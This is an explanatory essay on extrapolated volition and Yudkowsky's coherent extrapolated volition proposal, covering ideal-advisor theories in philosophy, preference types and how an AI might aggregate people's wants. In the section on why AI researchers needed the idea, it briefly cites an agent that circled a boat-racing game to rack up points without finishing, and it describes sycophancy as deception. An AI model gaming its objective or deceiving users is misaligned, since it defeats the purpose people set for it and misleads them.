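# Extrapolated volition in AI alignment, human decisions and education

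## What is the difference between what a person chooses and what that person would want?

Extrapolated volition is what a person would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more the person they wish to be. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an essay about what goal programmers should give a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human. He proposed that the AI act on the extrapolated wants of humankind where those wants agree, and called this coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Philosophers had similar ideas well before then. Arbital's online reference entry *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* lists the "ideal advisor" theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton among the closest. Roughly, these theories tie a person's good to what a better informed version of that person would advise. Doctors, parents and teachers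 reason the same way, usually without a name for it, when they set aside what someone asks for and go by what that person would want.

### Fred and the diamond

Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who faces two boxes, A and B, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in A, and asks a helper for box A. The helper knows it is in B. Fred's decision is to ask for box A, but his volition is box B, because he wants whichever box holds the diamond and is wrong about which one that is.

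Fred picks box A, but the diamond he wants is in box B. Yudkowsky gives four accounts of why a helper who simply hands him box A hasn't really helped. Fred will be disappointed with box A and would have been pleased with box B. He will later wish he had picked B. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and A was only his guess at which box that was. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have picked B.

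All four tests lead to the same answer here, which makes the case feel easy, but they are different tests. Suppose box B held a drug instead of a diamond, and the drug made whoever opened the box delighted to have opened it. Fred would be happy with B and would never regret it, so B passes the first two tests. It fails the other two because he never wanted the drug and wouldn't have chosen it if he had known what was in the box. Extrapolated volition relies mainly on the fourth test, what Fred would choose if he knew. A teacher who tells a class "you'll thank me later" is relying on the second.

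Knowing what Fred wants still leaves the helper with a choice about what to do. Yudkowsky mentions six possibilities, and they leave Fred in quite different positions:

| What the helper does | Does Fred get the diamond? | What Fred learns |
|---|---|---|
| Advises him to ask for box B | If he takes the advice | That the helper was worth listening to |
| Opens both boxes and lets him look | Yes, if he then picks B | Where the diamond is |
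| Hands him box B | Yes | That his guess was wrong |
| Destroys box A with a flamethrower | Yes, if he takes the box that is left | Perhaps only that the helper is alarming |
| Quietly moves the diamond into box A | Yes | Nothing; he thinks he guessed right |
| Lets him take box A and find it empty | No | Perhaps to choose more carefully |

Most teachers have done some version of each of these. Taking away a student's calculator, for example, is a version of the flamethrower. Moving the diamond is the strangest of the six, because Fred gets both what he asked for and what he wanted but leaves with a false belief about how good he is at guessing. Letting him err gives up this diamond for the sake of later ones, so it makes sense only if Fred will have more boxes to choose from and can bear to lose this one.

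### Directions of extrapolation

Fred was missing one fact. People can also choose something other than what they would want because they haven't thought enough, or because they don't understand or control themselves well. Arbital lists three corresponding directions in which to extrapolate a person.

What a person chooses can differ from what they would want if they knew more. For example, a friend asks for orange juice from the refrigerator, but there is only lemonade. Someone who brings the lemonade is guessing what the friend would ask for if they knew what was there. That guess would be wrong if the friend needed the juice for a cake, so even this small extrapolation requires knowing something about the friend as well as the refrigerator.

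The second direction is more thinking. Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks but who, after another week of thought, would prefer a simple method using three ropes and a teddy bear. More thinking improves this person's plan without changing the goal, but it can also change goals. Arbital's example is a person who wants revenge on a rival family but would give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. Arbital adds the condition that the arguments must not work by "hacking" the listener's brain. This condition is demanding because an extrapolation procedure then needs some way to tell a good argument from a merely persuasive one.

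The third direction is better self-knowledge and more self-control. Someone might campaign to outlaw green shoes and sincerely believe their motive is public-spirited. If they saw a printout of their own emotions, they would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and would drop the campaign. An example involving self-control is a smoker who wants a cigarette and also wants to stop wanting cigarettes.

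Yudkowsky also gives a more extreme example. Fred decides to kill Steve, explaining that Steve hurts people and someone needs to stop him. This is a rationalisation, because Fred hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated less, his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is Fred's decision but not part of his volition.

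That seems right about Steve, but this direction is harder to defend than the other two. The hatred belongs to Fred just as much as the moral belief does, and somebody has to decide which of them counts as what he would want. Arbital concedes that extra self-control raises the question of which parts of a self should control which others. Yudkowsky replies that Fred's own wish about the kind of person he wants to be should decide it.

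The helper can't observe the person's volition directly in any of these cases, so they need an extrapolation procedure, a rule that uses facts about a person to estimate what they would want. Yudkowsky calls this rule "the dynamic" and points out that giving a procedure this name doesn't ensure that it finds what the person would want. For example, the name could be given to a procedure that imagines Fred replaced with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves.

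### Spread, muddle and distance

Some extrapolations deserve more trust than others. Yudkowsky proposed three quantities to describe the differences, and he admitted that they were ad hoc.

Spread is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated volition is. There is no spread if a person will definitely want a banana tomorrow, or definitely won't. If there is a 30% chance that they will want one, depending on things nobody can know or compute, their volition about the banana has some spread.

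Muddle is how much a person's extrapolated wants contradict each other. Suppose a person would not want a banana if they got one tomorrow, but would complain indignantly if they didn't. Even a helper who predicted both reactions perfectly would have no way to satisfy them. Fred becomes muddled if he refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, refuses to discuss what should happen if he is mistaken, and would still be outraged to find box A empty.

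Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated want to the person as they are now. It also reflects how firm the steps were that led there. Yudkowsky's zero point is the actual decision, and he marks three distances from it:

- At short distance, the person would readily agree once someone explained. The lemonade and box B are both here.
- At medium distance, the person would need long education and argument, after which the conclusion would look obvious in hindsight. He puts sparing Steve here.
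- At long distance, the person would find the want incomprehensible. They wouldn't be annoyed by it or argue with it. They just wouldn't follow.

To illustrate great distance, he imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what code Fred would want a superintelligent AI to run. Fred would need years of schooling before he could answer. That schooling could produce different Freds with different answers, so there is also spread, and today's Fred probably wouldn't recognise any of them as himself. Even so, today's Fred would not want anyone to build an AI that filled the solar system with paperclips. A person's volition can be very distant on one question and close on a related one, especially when the related question is about what to avoid.

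Extrapolating further can make the answer more or less certain. A person might be torn between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City, but would predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. Here, the person's wish to be better reduces the spread of possible answers. The same wish can greatly increase the spread if the person has no settled idea of what a better version of themselves would be like.

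### Stated, revealed, informed and reflective preferences

Writers on AI and economics usually talk about preferences where Yudkowsky talks about volition, and they use "preference" to mean several different things. For example, a student in a statistics course tells her tutor that she wants to pass, but in the evenings she watches videos instead of studying. If she thought it through, she would want to understand the subject.

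Her stated preference is to pass. It deserves weight, but it can be too modest. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that people with few opportunities learn to want less. If this student has learned from years of poor marks to expect little from herself, a pass may be the most she thinks she can ask for.

Her revealed preference, the one her behaviour suggests, is for videos. Anyone can observe this kind of preference, but many different goals fit the same behaviour, a problem that the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell named "degeneracy". She may like videos more than statistics, be exhausted, or have decided that studying won't help. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that people also click on links that neither benefit them nor reflect their values. The gap between stated and revealed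 preferences matters for chatbots because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that people say they want accuracy but reward answers that agree with them.

A student's informed preference is what she would want if she were rational and had the relevant facts. She might learn that next year's courses all build on this one and decide to study after all. But facts mostly correct her view of how to get what she wants, and a perfectly informed student could still want only a bare pass. Gabriel cites David Hume for the view that full information and sound reasoning about means are compatible with any goal, including self-destructive and malicious ones.

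A reflective preference is one the student would hold, and stand by, after informed reflection. When she reflects, she also asks whether she wants passing to be her goal for the course. In the story above, she ends up wanting to understand statistics. Another student could reflect just as carefully and conclude, contrary to the tutor's hopes, that a pass is enough because the time is better spent on music.

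What a person would want on reflection can depend on when they reflect. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines "reflective endorsement" by whether a person's preferences at the end of a course of events still support it, so the result depends on which end point is chosen. The student might give one answer on the night after the exam and another in ten years. She may also have no preference until she reflects. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) draws on research suggesting that in new situations people rarely have preferences already and instead form them by reflecting. If so, the tutor who asks "what do you really want from this course?" is helping to produce the answer, and a different question might have produced a different one.

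This is some reason not to treat any of the four as final. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, and that preferences are therefore evidence about those things. The student's wish to pass might be evidence that she wants a particular job, or that she doesn't want to disappoint a parent, and a tutor would do well to find out which.

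### Why AI researchers needed the idea

An AI that does exactly what people tell it can go badly wrong. Gabriel recalls King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got what he asked for. Gabriel also describes a real case in which researchers trained an AI agent to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, and it circled endlessly, scoring highly but never finishing the race.

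Yudkowsky argues that writing down a few good principles is no better. He supposes that human psychology contains 245 drives. Programmers who choose ten principles will at best give the AI rough copies of ten drives, and it will ignore the other 235. He illustrates this with the story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect human life and prevent pain but disregard liberty. He grants that human minds don't literally work this way, but the argument depends only on the list of principles being much shorter than the list of things people care about.

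An alternative is value learning, in which an AI infers what people value instead of having programmers write it down. In one version, inverse reinforcement learning, the AI observes people's behaviour and infers the goals that would explain it. Gabriel objects that this isn't enough on its own, because the people it observes may be mistaken. An AI that inferred this student's values from how she spends her evenings would find her more videos. Under extrapolated volition, the AI is supposed to infer what people would want, rather than the goals that explain what they do.

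AI companies now ask their models for a modest version of this. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, in October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models should understand what people intend and value instead of just following instructions literally. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example in which a model helping someone compare job offers may use a priority they mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it shows the assumption and lets them correct it. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's equivalent document for its Claude models, accepts a user's reliance on the AI if the user "would endorse on reflection" that reliance. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. In Yudkowsky's terms these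 are short-distance extrapolations, and the person can object if the model gets them wrong.

If the person objects, or never gets the chance to, the helper's action may be paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with the person's choice, without their consent, for their own good. Advising Fred or opening the boxes isn't paternalistic, but burning box A is. Secretly moving the diamond is a subtler case, because Fred gets the box he chose but the helper controls the outcome. Kazeev and Phan describe sycophancy (telling people what they like to hear) as deception to win approval, and paternalism as its mirror image, deception to bring about good outcomes. They would rule out both, even if the paternalistic deception turned out well.

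Being right about Fred's volition doesn't by itself give the helper permission to override his decision. Yudkowsky warned against extrapolating a friend's volition past the point where the friend would readily agree. Fred's volition may also cover more than diamonds. If, on reflection, he would want to choose his own boxes and sometimes get them wrong, a helper who always hands him the right one overlooks part of what he wants.

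## What would an AI built on coherent extrapolated volition do?

Under Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, a superintelligent AI would work out what everyone alive would want, as Fred's helper had to do for one man, and would act only on the wants that people shared. Yudkowsky guessed that the AI would give civilisation emergency first aid, without doing humanity's work for it or deciding its future. He didn't want people to dwell on such guesses, though. Members of his mailing list who wanted to argue about what CEV would produce first had to donate to his institute, at $10 for 48 hours. His essay is mostly about how the AI should reach its answer, and what should happen if it can't.

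### The definition, clause by clause

The definition is a single sentence with eight clauses, which Yudkowsky calls poetic and then explains one at a time.

Three of the clauses are familiar from the example of Fred. The AI should act on what people would wish if they "knew more", "thought faster" (which also covers thinking better) and were "more the people we wished we were". These clauses keep the AI from granting requests based on a mistake, carrying out clumsy plans, or acting on impulses that people reject in themselves.

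The AI should also suppose that people "had grown up farther together". Opinions develop through contact with others, so an AI that extrapolated each person alone would predict who they'd become in isolation. Yudkowsky thought that some social forces make people nicer, and he wanted the extrapolation to include them. He allowed that people might want to leave other social forces out. For example, the AI needn't search for the most appealing trash-talk TV show and work out how it would affect everyone.

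Two clauses limit what the AI may act on. It should act where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges" and where wishes "cohere rather than interfere". The extrapolation diverges when humankind's later wants depend on big decisions it may still have to make. The AI should then leave the options open and wait, because otherwise it might treat one possible future as the prediction and so make the decision itself. Wishes interfere when people want incompatible things, and the second clause keeps the AI from simply picking a side. People's wants may not all agree, and Yudkowsky has explained that "coherent" means the AI should act only on the parts that do.

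The remaining clauses are about the procedure. People's wants should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so before the AI works out Fred's volition, it checks whether Fred would want a particular desire to count. A smoker who wants to stop wanting cigarettes might prefer the AI to leave the craving out. People's wants should also be "interpreted as we wish that interpreted", which allows the procedure to rewrite or replace itself so that people aren't stuck with the programmers' first attempt.

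This looks circular, because the AI would have to extrapolate people to find out how they wish to be extrapolated. Yudkowsky's solution is to work in steps. The AI can first ask how you would define wisdom if you knew more and thought faster, since it doesn't yet know what "wiser" means. It can then imagine a version of you that is wiser by that definition, ask again, and repeat this until the definition stops changing, keeping track of how far that version has moved from the actual you. He argues that this process can reach a steady state, but he doesn't show that it will.

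### Coherence and influence

Coherence is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wants, not countered by strong disagreement. It rises when more people share a wish, feel it more strongly, or have a more settled philosophy behind it. It falls when people actively disagree, but falls less if their opposition is muddled. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong and clear preference of 10% of humanity might therefore counter a minor, muddled preference of 60%.

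Yudkowsky gives no formula, so these numbers are only an illustration. Of a hundred people, sixty would want the AI to take a particular action, with a strength of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their wants are muddled, which halves their weight. Ten would oppose it with a strength of 0.9 and no muddle, and the other thirty don't care.

| | People | Strength | Factor for muddle | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
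| In favour | 60 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 60 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 6 |
| Against | 10 | 0.9 | 1 | 10 × 0.9 = 9 |

The ten prevail, so the AI does nothing. But if the sixty had been clear about what they wanted, their weight would have been 12 and they would have won. The essay doesn't specify how much muddle reduces a group's weight or give a common scale for how strongly different people want things, and the result depends on both.

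Yudkowsky thinks it might be enough for the AI to predict roughly how many people would agree on something, even if no single person is predictable. For example, it might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree.

Counting how strongly people want something protects minorities who care a lot. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, gives the example of animal-rights activists. Most people wouldn't gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligent AI, so a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it without having to seize control of the AI.

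Spiteful minorities might also benefit, depending on how the AI combines people's wants. Arbital mentions a "parliamentary model" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which representatives of different views bargain and can use their limited influence on what matters most to them. In Bostrom's original version, if the talks fail, one of them is chosen at random as dictator. Thomas Cederborg, a critic of CEV, saw that this could be disastrous. Suppose 1% of people would like to create a hell for everyone else. The other 99% value that hell at −100 and the heaven any of them would create at +1. If the talks fail, they can expect 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. Even a future worth 0 to them would be better, so the 1% can demand practically everything. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out the random dictator. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, possibly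 including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

Yudkowsky uses "influence" for the actions the AI takes to serve goals on which people's extrapolated wants cohere. The more an action narrows the future, the more agreement it needs. Preventing one particular disaster needs less agreement than steering humankind into one particular future, because it leaves almost every other future open. In the illustration, the ten only had to block something. If they had wanted the AI to remake everyone's lives in some specific way, a lead of 9 to 6 would have fallen far short of the agreement needed.

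It is also easier to predict what people would reject than what they would choose, as with Fred the hunter-gatherer and the paperclips. Distance and spread should weaken the case for imposing something much faster than the case for forbidding something. Yudkowsky gives the example of an 80% probability that our unimaginably distant future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't follow. That isn't a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but it probably is a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

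One difficulty is that people can describe almost any action as preventing something. An AI that made everyone vegetarian would be preventing meat-eating. Yudkowsky's rule depends on how much of the future stays open, not on how the action is labeled. But he doesn't explain how an AI would measure that openness.

### The initial procedure

Yudkowsky hoped that programmers wouldn't have to get the extrapolation procedure exactly right, because the AI would use it mainly to find a better one. The AI would start by working out which procedure people would want it to use. More generally, it would work out what code humanity would want it to run, and that code might not extrapolate anyone's volition. People might want a constitution, a legislature or a different kind of AI. If they wanted no such AI at all, it would shut itself down.

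Yudkowsky regarded the ability to correct programmers' mistakes as CEV's main advantage over a list of moral principles. If the programmers choose four principles and get one wrong, the AI has no reason to correct it. Under CEV, the AI is supposed to look for mistakes that people would later regret and change the rules before people have to live with the consequences.

The first procedure still has to work well enough to answer very hard questions, since the AI has nothing else to start from. Yudkowsky concedes that different initial procedures might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard. He doesn't mind, as long as people end up somewhere good. But an AI can't confirm that they have just by checking that its final procedure is best by its own standard.

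He kept this separate from the question of whether CEV would make a "Nice Place to Live", a world that an AI goes on running according to humankind's extrapolated volition. He thought it might, with some extra rules. The AI would set a few background conditions that work like laws of nature, without optimising the details of anyone's life. People could learn all the conditions and use them to predict and change their world. Ageing is a background condition of our present world that he would remove.

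He argued that none of these extra rules belongs in the initial procedure, because they are guesses, make the programmers' job harder, and matter only if people choose to live in such a world. They are also hard to remove once added.

Yudkowsky realised only after writing the essay that he had been mixing up these two purposes. He left the original text in place and announced that it was already obsolete after two days. The obsolete parts included the rules about coherence and influence. If every change to the procedure needs broad agreement, people may never agree to change the rule that requires it. So he moved those rules to the "Nice Place to Live" and said that they should appear in the initial procedure only if they wouldn't make that procedure too hard to change. The illustration with the sixty and the ten therefore shows how an AI might govern, but not necessarily how it would decide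 to rewrite itself.

Yudkowsky called his essay on CEV obsolete but kept CEV as the initial procedure, while warning that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. An older LessWrong wiki entry on the proposal overstates this by reporting that he considered CEV itself obsolete almost immediately.

### Starting from everyone

An AI could instead give each person what that person would want, without combining people's wants. Yudkowsky thought this might be reasonable eventually, but that an AI shouldn't start this way. The programmers would have to write rules for who counts as an individual and for what happens when one person's wants affect another person. If the AI serves everyone separately, nobody's extrapolated volition can rewrite those rules, so the programmers' mistakes become permanent. If the AI starts with humankind as a whole, people can later choose an individual system. He said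 he would start with individuals if it were only possible to switch from an individual system to a collective one.

Christian Rovner, who sent in questions about the proposal, was uncomfortable with this because a majority could coerce people who only wanted to be left alone. Yudkowsky admitted that it could, and said that if libertarianism is correct, he was wrong to design CEV this way. But he refused to write a bill of rights into the initial procedure, because the programmers would then be deciding for everyone. He also expected that if he wrote ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that humankind's extrapolated volition would add a bill of rights at the next step.

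The argument about which switch is possible has a gap, because a collective can also do things that nobody can later undo. Yudkowsky considers a world in which 80% of people are selfish even after extrapolation, and he accepts that they might vote to exclude the other 20% from the procedure, or to make sure that the 20% also grew up selfish. The excluded people would then have no more power to rewrite the rules than under a badly designed individual system. Starting from everyone keeps more options open only if the first collective decision isn't terrible.

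### Moral growth, programmers and the risk of a fight

Yudkowsky designed CEV this way partly because morality changes. When he wrote the essay, many people could still remember segregated buses in America. He expected later generations to be equally appalled by something that seems normal now, and his candidates included keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. An AI with fixed principles would preserve whatever mistakes its programmers shared with their contemporaries.

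Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who give an AI the goal of bringing about glorious deaths in battle. The Greeks couldn't have listed the values of a later age, but they might have noticed that people change their minds when they learn facts, hear arguments or understand themselves better, and they could have told the AI to follow those changes. Telling it to predict what people will think in a thousand years wouldn't be as good, because the AI would itself affect what they thought, and without its help people might by then have damaged their own minds.

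Yudkowsky also didn't want programmers to have a bigger say than anyone else. He imagines al-Qaeda members writing a superintelligent AI, and supposes they are careful enough to worry about their own errors. Telling them to adopt his values would be as useless as their telling him to study the Qur'an. But they might each accept the advice he decided to follow himself, which was to look to what they would think if they knew more, and to include everyone in the world.

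This advice appeals to both sides partly because they expect different things from it. His imaginary terrorists think that everyone would see the truth of Islam on reflection. Arbital compares the situation to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other program their figure into an AI, and neither would be satisfied with a figure in between, but both would let experiments decide. Arbital admits that agreement is easier to get before the AI has produced an answer. The scientists can also measure the electron, whereas people who disagree about values may have no similar fact to settle the matter, so the losing side might have less reason to accept the result.

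Another aim was to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI. If it will act on everyone's extrapolated wants whoever builds it, there is less to gain from building it first. Arbital recommends counting all living humans because that is an obvious line that people could agree on without much negotiation. Animals and the dead would count only to the extent that living people would care about them on reflection. One reason for not counting animals directly is that they can't withdraw their support from the project if it leaves them out. Young children and tribes who have never heard of AI can't either, but Arbital includes them because ignoring them would be unkind. That seems right, but it means the line depends partly on a moral judgement that people can dispute.

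A commenter on the Arbital entry doubts that counting every living person equally is the obvious choice. Rich people might say that influence should follow wealth, traditionalists might want to include everyone who has ever lived, and parents of large families might want to count future generations. Giving each living person an equal share would also greatly reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator whose cooperation the project needs. I find nothing in the entry that solves this problem.

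Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, gives a different reason not to fight. He uses "CEV" for what one person would want after enormous reflection, dropping the requirement that many people agree. He argues that most people, including most dictators, would on reflection want a world full of flourishing beings, so having the wrong person win would be much less bad than having an AI with inhuman values. Several commenters think cruelty could survive reflection. Habryka still wants broad representation, partly to avoid an arms race.

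### When the AI should stop

Sometimes the extrapolation will have too much spread and muddle to give a usable answer. Yudkowsky says the AI must not guess in that case. It should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. Humanity may turn out not to want anything in the relevant sense, and the AI has to be able to report that.

He would let the AI try a few other methods first. For example, it could extrapolate less far or further, or take the steps in a different order. But it shouldn't search through hundreds of procedures until one happens to produce agreement.

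In Arbital's example, people might all want to avoid being turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent the first and leave the toppings alone. If it couldn't find agreement even about the paperclips, the programmers should suspect that their procedure is flawed. One person's preferences can also conflict. Someone might prefer onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Arbital suggests offering all three at once and seeing what they pick, or letting them choose their own toppings and only making sure the pizza isn't poisonous.

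More worryingly, the AI might find a clear answer that is horrible. Yudkowsky considers appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome before the AI acts and answers yes or no. The Judge can stop the AI but can't tell it what to do instead. Yudkowsky argues that if programmers could make corrections, they would soon be choosing the future themselves.

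Using an off switch repeatedly would give programmers limited control over the future, because they could keep rejecting outcomes until they got one they liked. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts. Choosing one of three options takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, so he describes this as 1.6 bits of influence over the future. Choosing one of sixteen would take 4 bits, and he thinks anyone who needs that many attempts should rethink the whole strategy.

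The Judge might also reject a good future. Someone from the America of 1800 would be horrified by much of the America of 2000, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Yudkowsky thinks that any future much better than the present will contain something that shocks us. The Greeks in Arbital's example would be dismayed by the lack of glorious deaths in our world, but if they refused to look, a mistake in their code might turn the world into paperclips. Arbital treats this as a trade-off between safety and the temptation to interfere. To limit the temptation, it suggests putting the Judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn only that the answer was no. Yudkowsky wasn't sure whether a Last Judge would be necessary, and he warned that setting one up safely would be difficult.

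For the case of the selfish majority, Arbital proposes a longer process:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone, and then separately extrapolates the people who contributed to the project. The contributors' extrapolated volition can accept or reject the result for everyone, but can't edit it.
2. If it rejects the result, the AI extrapolates everyone again, this time leaving out the parts of people's extrapolated decision-making that would ignore everyone else if they had unchecked power.
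3. The contributors' extrapolated volition votes on this new result. If it rejects that too, the AI shuts down safely.

Arbital's defence of the second step is that people who think it's fine to act without regard for others can't complain when others leave them out. But the process still gives contributors a veto that nobody else has. Yudkowsky's essay was much stricter, saying that anyone who tampers with CEV to make sure it comes out right might as well abandon it.

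### Bostrom and Yudkowsky's later position

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses CEV as one form of "indirect normativity". The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Indirect normativity* defines this as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example by referring to what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. *Superintelligence 14*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, describes it as outsourcing the problem of deciding what an AI should do. The guide also mentions a common argument for outsourcing it, that a nearly correct description of what people want might be almost worthless, like a phone number with one wrong digit. People disagree about how far this is true of values.

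Another indirect approach is to tell the AI to do whatever is morally right and let it work out what that is. *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies – Chapter 13* (2020), a reader's summary of Bostrom's chapter, explains that if the AI couldn't find any suitable moral truths, it would fall back on CEV or shut down. If there are moral truths that people wouldn't care about even on full reflection, an AI aiming at moral rightness would act on them, but one built on CEV wouldn't. In 2004, Yudkowsky replied to people who were sure of their moral theory that if any open-minded person would have to accept it, CEV would arrive at it too.

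Yudkowsky has since become much more cautious about when anyone should try CEV. The Arbital entry reserves it for developers who are extremely confident that they can align a very advanced AI on complicated targets. It recommends that the first such AI be a "Task AGI", which carries out limited jobs that people give it. CEV might then be a goal that everyone on the project could accept for their second AI.

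An AI built on CEV would have an open-ended mission and act on its own, which makes any mistake harder to contain. Its goal is also self-referential. Even phrases like "know more" are difficult to define without relying on human values, so programmers might first have to build an AI that understands what they mean and then explain CEV to it. Yudkowsky already called the technical side the hard part in 2004, but at that time he was describing what the AI his institute hoped to build should do. In the later Arbital version, CEV is a plan for after the immediate danger has passed.

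By 2025 he thought that even discussing it could do harm. In September of that year, he and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their central claim is that people would by default lose control of superhuman AI. In the book's online supplement, MIRI's *Aligned to whom?* describes CEV as "our own stab" at the question of whose values a superintelligent AI should follow. It still recommends extrapolating all living humans, as the default on which people who disagree could coordinate. The AI would look for where people would agree and, where they disagree fundamentally, for shared principles for handling the disagreement. It would only have to solve enough of the problems in human life to avoid a catastrophe.

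MIRI calls the question of what a superintelligent AI should do mostly a distraction for now, because nobody knows how to give an AI any particular goal. It says that debating the question also encourages governments to see such an AI as a prize and race to build it, so it urges them to stop the race first. In 2004 Yudkowsky hoped that CEV would leave people with less to fight over. MIRI still counts that in the proposal's favour, but it doesn't want an agreement to halt development to wait until people settle whose values count.

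## Does an idealised self speak for the actual person?

Any plan to act on what humankind would want has to start with individual people. Suppose an AI could perfectly predict Fred's extrapolated volition, which is what an imagined, better informed version of him (his idealised self) would want. The actual Fred could still ask why that version's wants should count as his own. He could also ask which idealised self the AI is using, since different ways of improving him might produce versions who want different things. Philosophers were arguing about both questions well before Yudkowsky's essay, mostly without AI in mind, and most of their arguments apply to CEV with little change.

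### Observers, life plans and advisors

The idea goes back at least to Henry Sidgwick, who in 1874 considered equating a person's future good with what they would desire now if they accurately foresaw the consequences of everything they could do. Later philosophers disagreed about whose reactions should count and what those reactions should explain.

Roderick Firth's ideal observer theory (1952) explains what moral terms mean. To call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. Such an observer knows all the non-ethical facts and can picture them vividly. The observer isn't an improved version of any particular person, so what is wrong doesn't depend on who is asking.

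Richard Brandt proposed a test, called "cognitive psychotherapy", for what it is rational for a particular person to want. The person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind, and the desires that remain count as rational. For example, someone might crave a prestigious job but lose the craving after repeatedly picturing an ordinary workday in it.

John Rawls held that a person's good is the plan of life they would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts, including what it would be like to carry out each plan. He also described reflective equilibrium, a way of working out moral views in which you compare your general principles with your judgements about particular cases and adjust both until they fit together. You can start doing this as the person you already are, but nobody has said exactly how much weight to give a neat principle when it conflicts with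 a strong intuition.

Loeb (1995) identifies two intuitions that make informed-desire theories attractive. The first is that a person's good should have some connection to what moves them. The second is that what would move them if they were fully informed is an improvement on what moves them when they are ignorant. These intuitions can conflict, because the more a theory idealises someone, the less its results may have to do with the actual person.

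### Why Railton asks for advice

Peter Railton's ideal advisor theory is an attempt to have both. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, retraces the steps that lead to it. The simplest theory is that whatever I desire is good for me. This fails if I desire a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects, so the next theory is that what I would desire if I were fully informed is good for me. But I might not understand the information, and I might only be able to learn some of it, such as how a film would affect me, through experience. The idealised version of me must therefore also be cleverer, have experienced all the lives open to me, and choose effective means to my ends.

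In Shemmer's example, an uneducated labourer has an idealised self who has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving theorems. That self is by now a very different person and would love to spend the day on a difficult problem. This tells us very little about how the labourer should spend his day.

Railton's solution is to ask what the idealised self would want the actual self to want in the actual self's situation. The mathematician might then recommend a good evening class, or just shorter hours. Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who posts as crazy88 give a simpler example in a 2013 article comparing ideal advisor theories with CEV. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts. Their fully informed self already knows, so has no desire to look it up, but would still advise the actual person to.

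Shemmer thinks Railton leaves out how the advisor should decide what to recommend. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, he is probably thinking of his own convenience. Similarly, an idealised self might want leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self, but that wouldn't make hard work good for the actual self. We could require the advisor to be benevolent, but being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone, and "good for someone" is what the theory is meant to explain.

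Shemmer proposes instead that the advisor must be able, at least in principle, to justify the advice to someone the actual person has good reason to trust. For example, an idealised self might convert to a religion when the facts permit conversion but don't require it, and want his actual self to convert too. He can't justify this to anyone who hasn't already converted, so his wish doesn't count. Shemmer considers this the only workable reading of Railton, but argues that it no longer matches what people ordinarily mean by well-being.

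The same question arises for CEV. Our extrapolated selves might want a world that suits them rather than us, so CEV has to specify whether the AI should act on what they would want for themselves or for us.

### What "right" refers to

Railton's theory is about what is good for a person. Yudkowsky made a larger claim, that when we ask what is right, we are asking about the result of an extrapolation. The entry on extrapolated volition, now also on LessWrong, compares rightness to the number of apples on a table. Counting is a procedure that takes a description of the table and gives the number six, even though no label on the apples reads "six". Rightness would be the result of a far more complicated procedure, which starts with everything we now value and takes into account the arguments that would change our minds and our own standards for which of those arguments are valid.

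Yudkowsky denies that this makes morality depend on whatever people happen to want. If you took a pill that made you want to kill people, killing still wouldn't be right, because your present mind fixes which procedure you mean by "right". The pill would change what you want without changing what is right, just as a drug that made you count six apples as seven wouldn't add an apple to the table.

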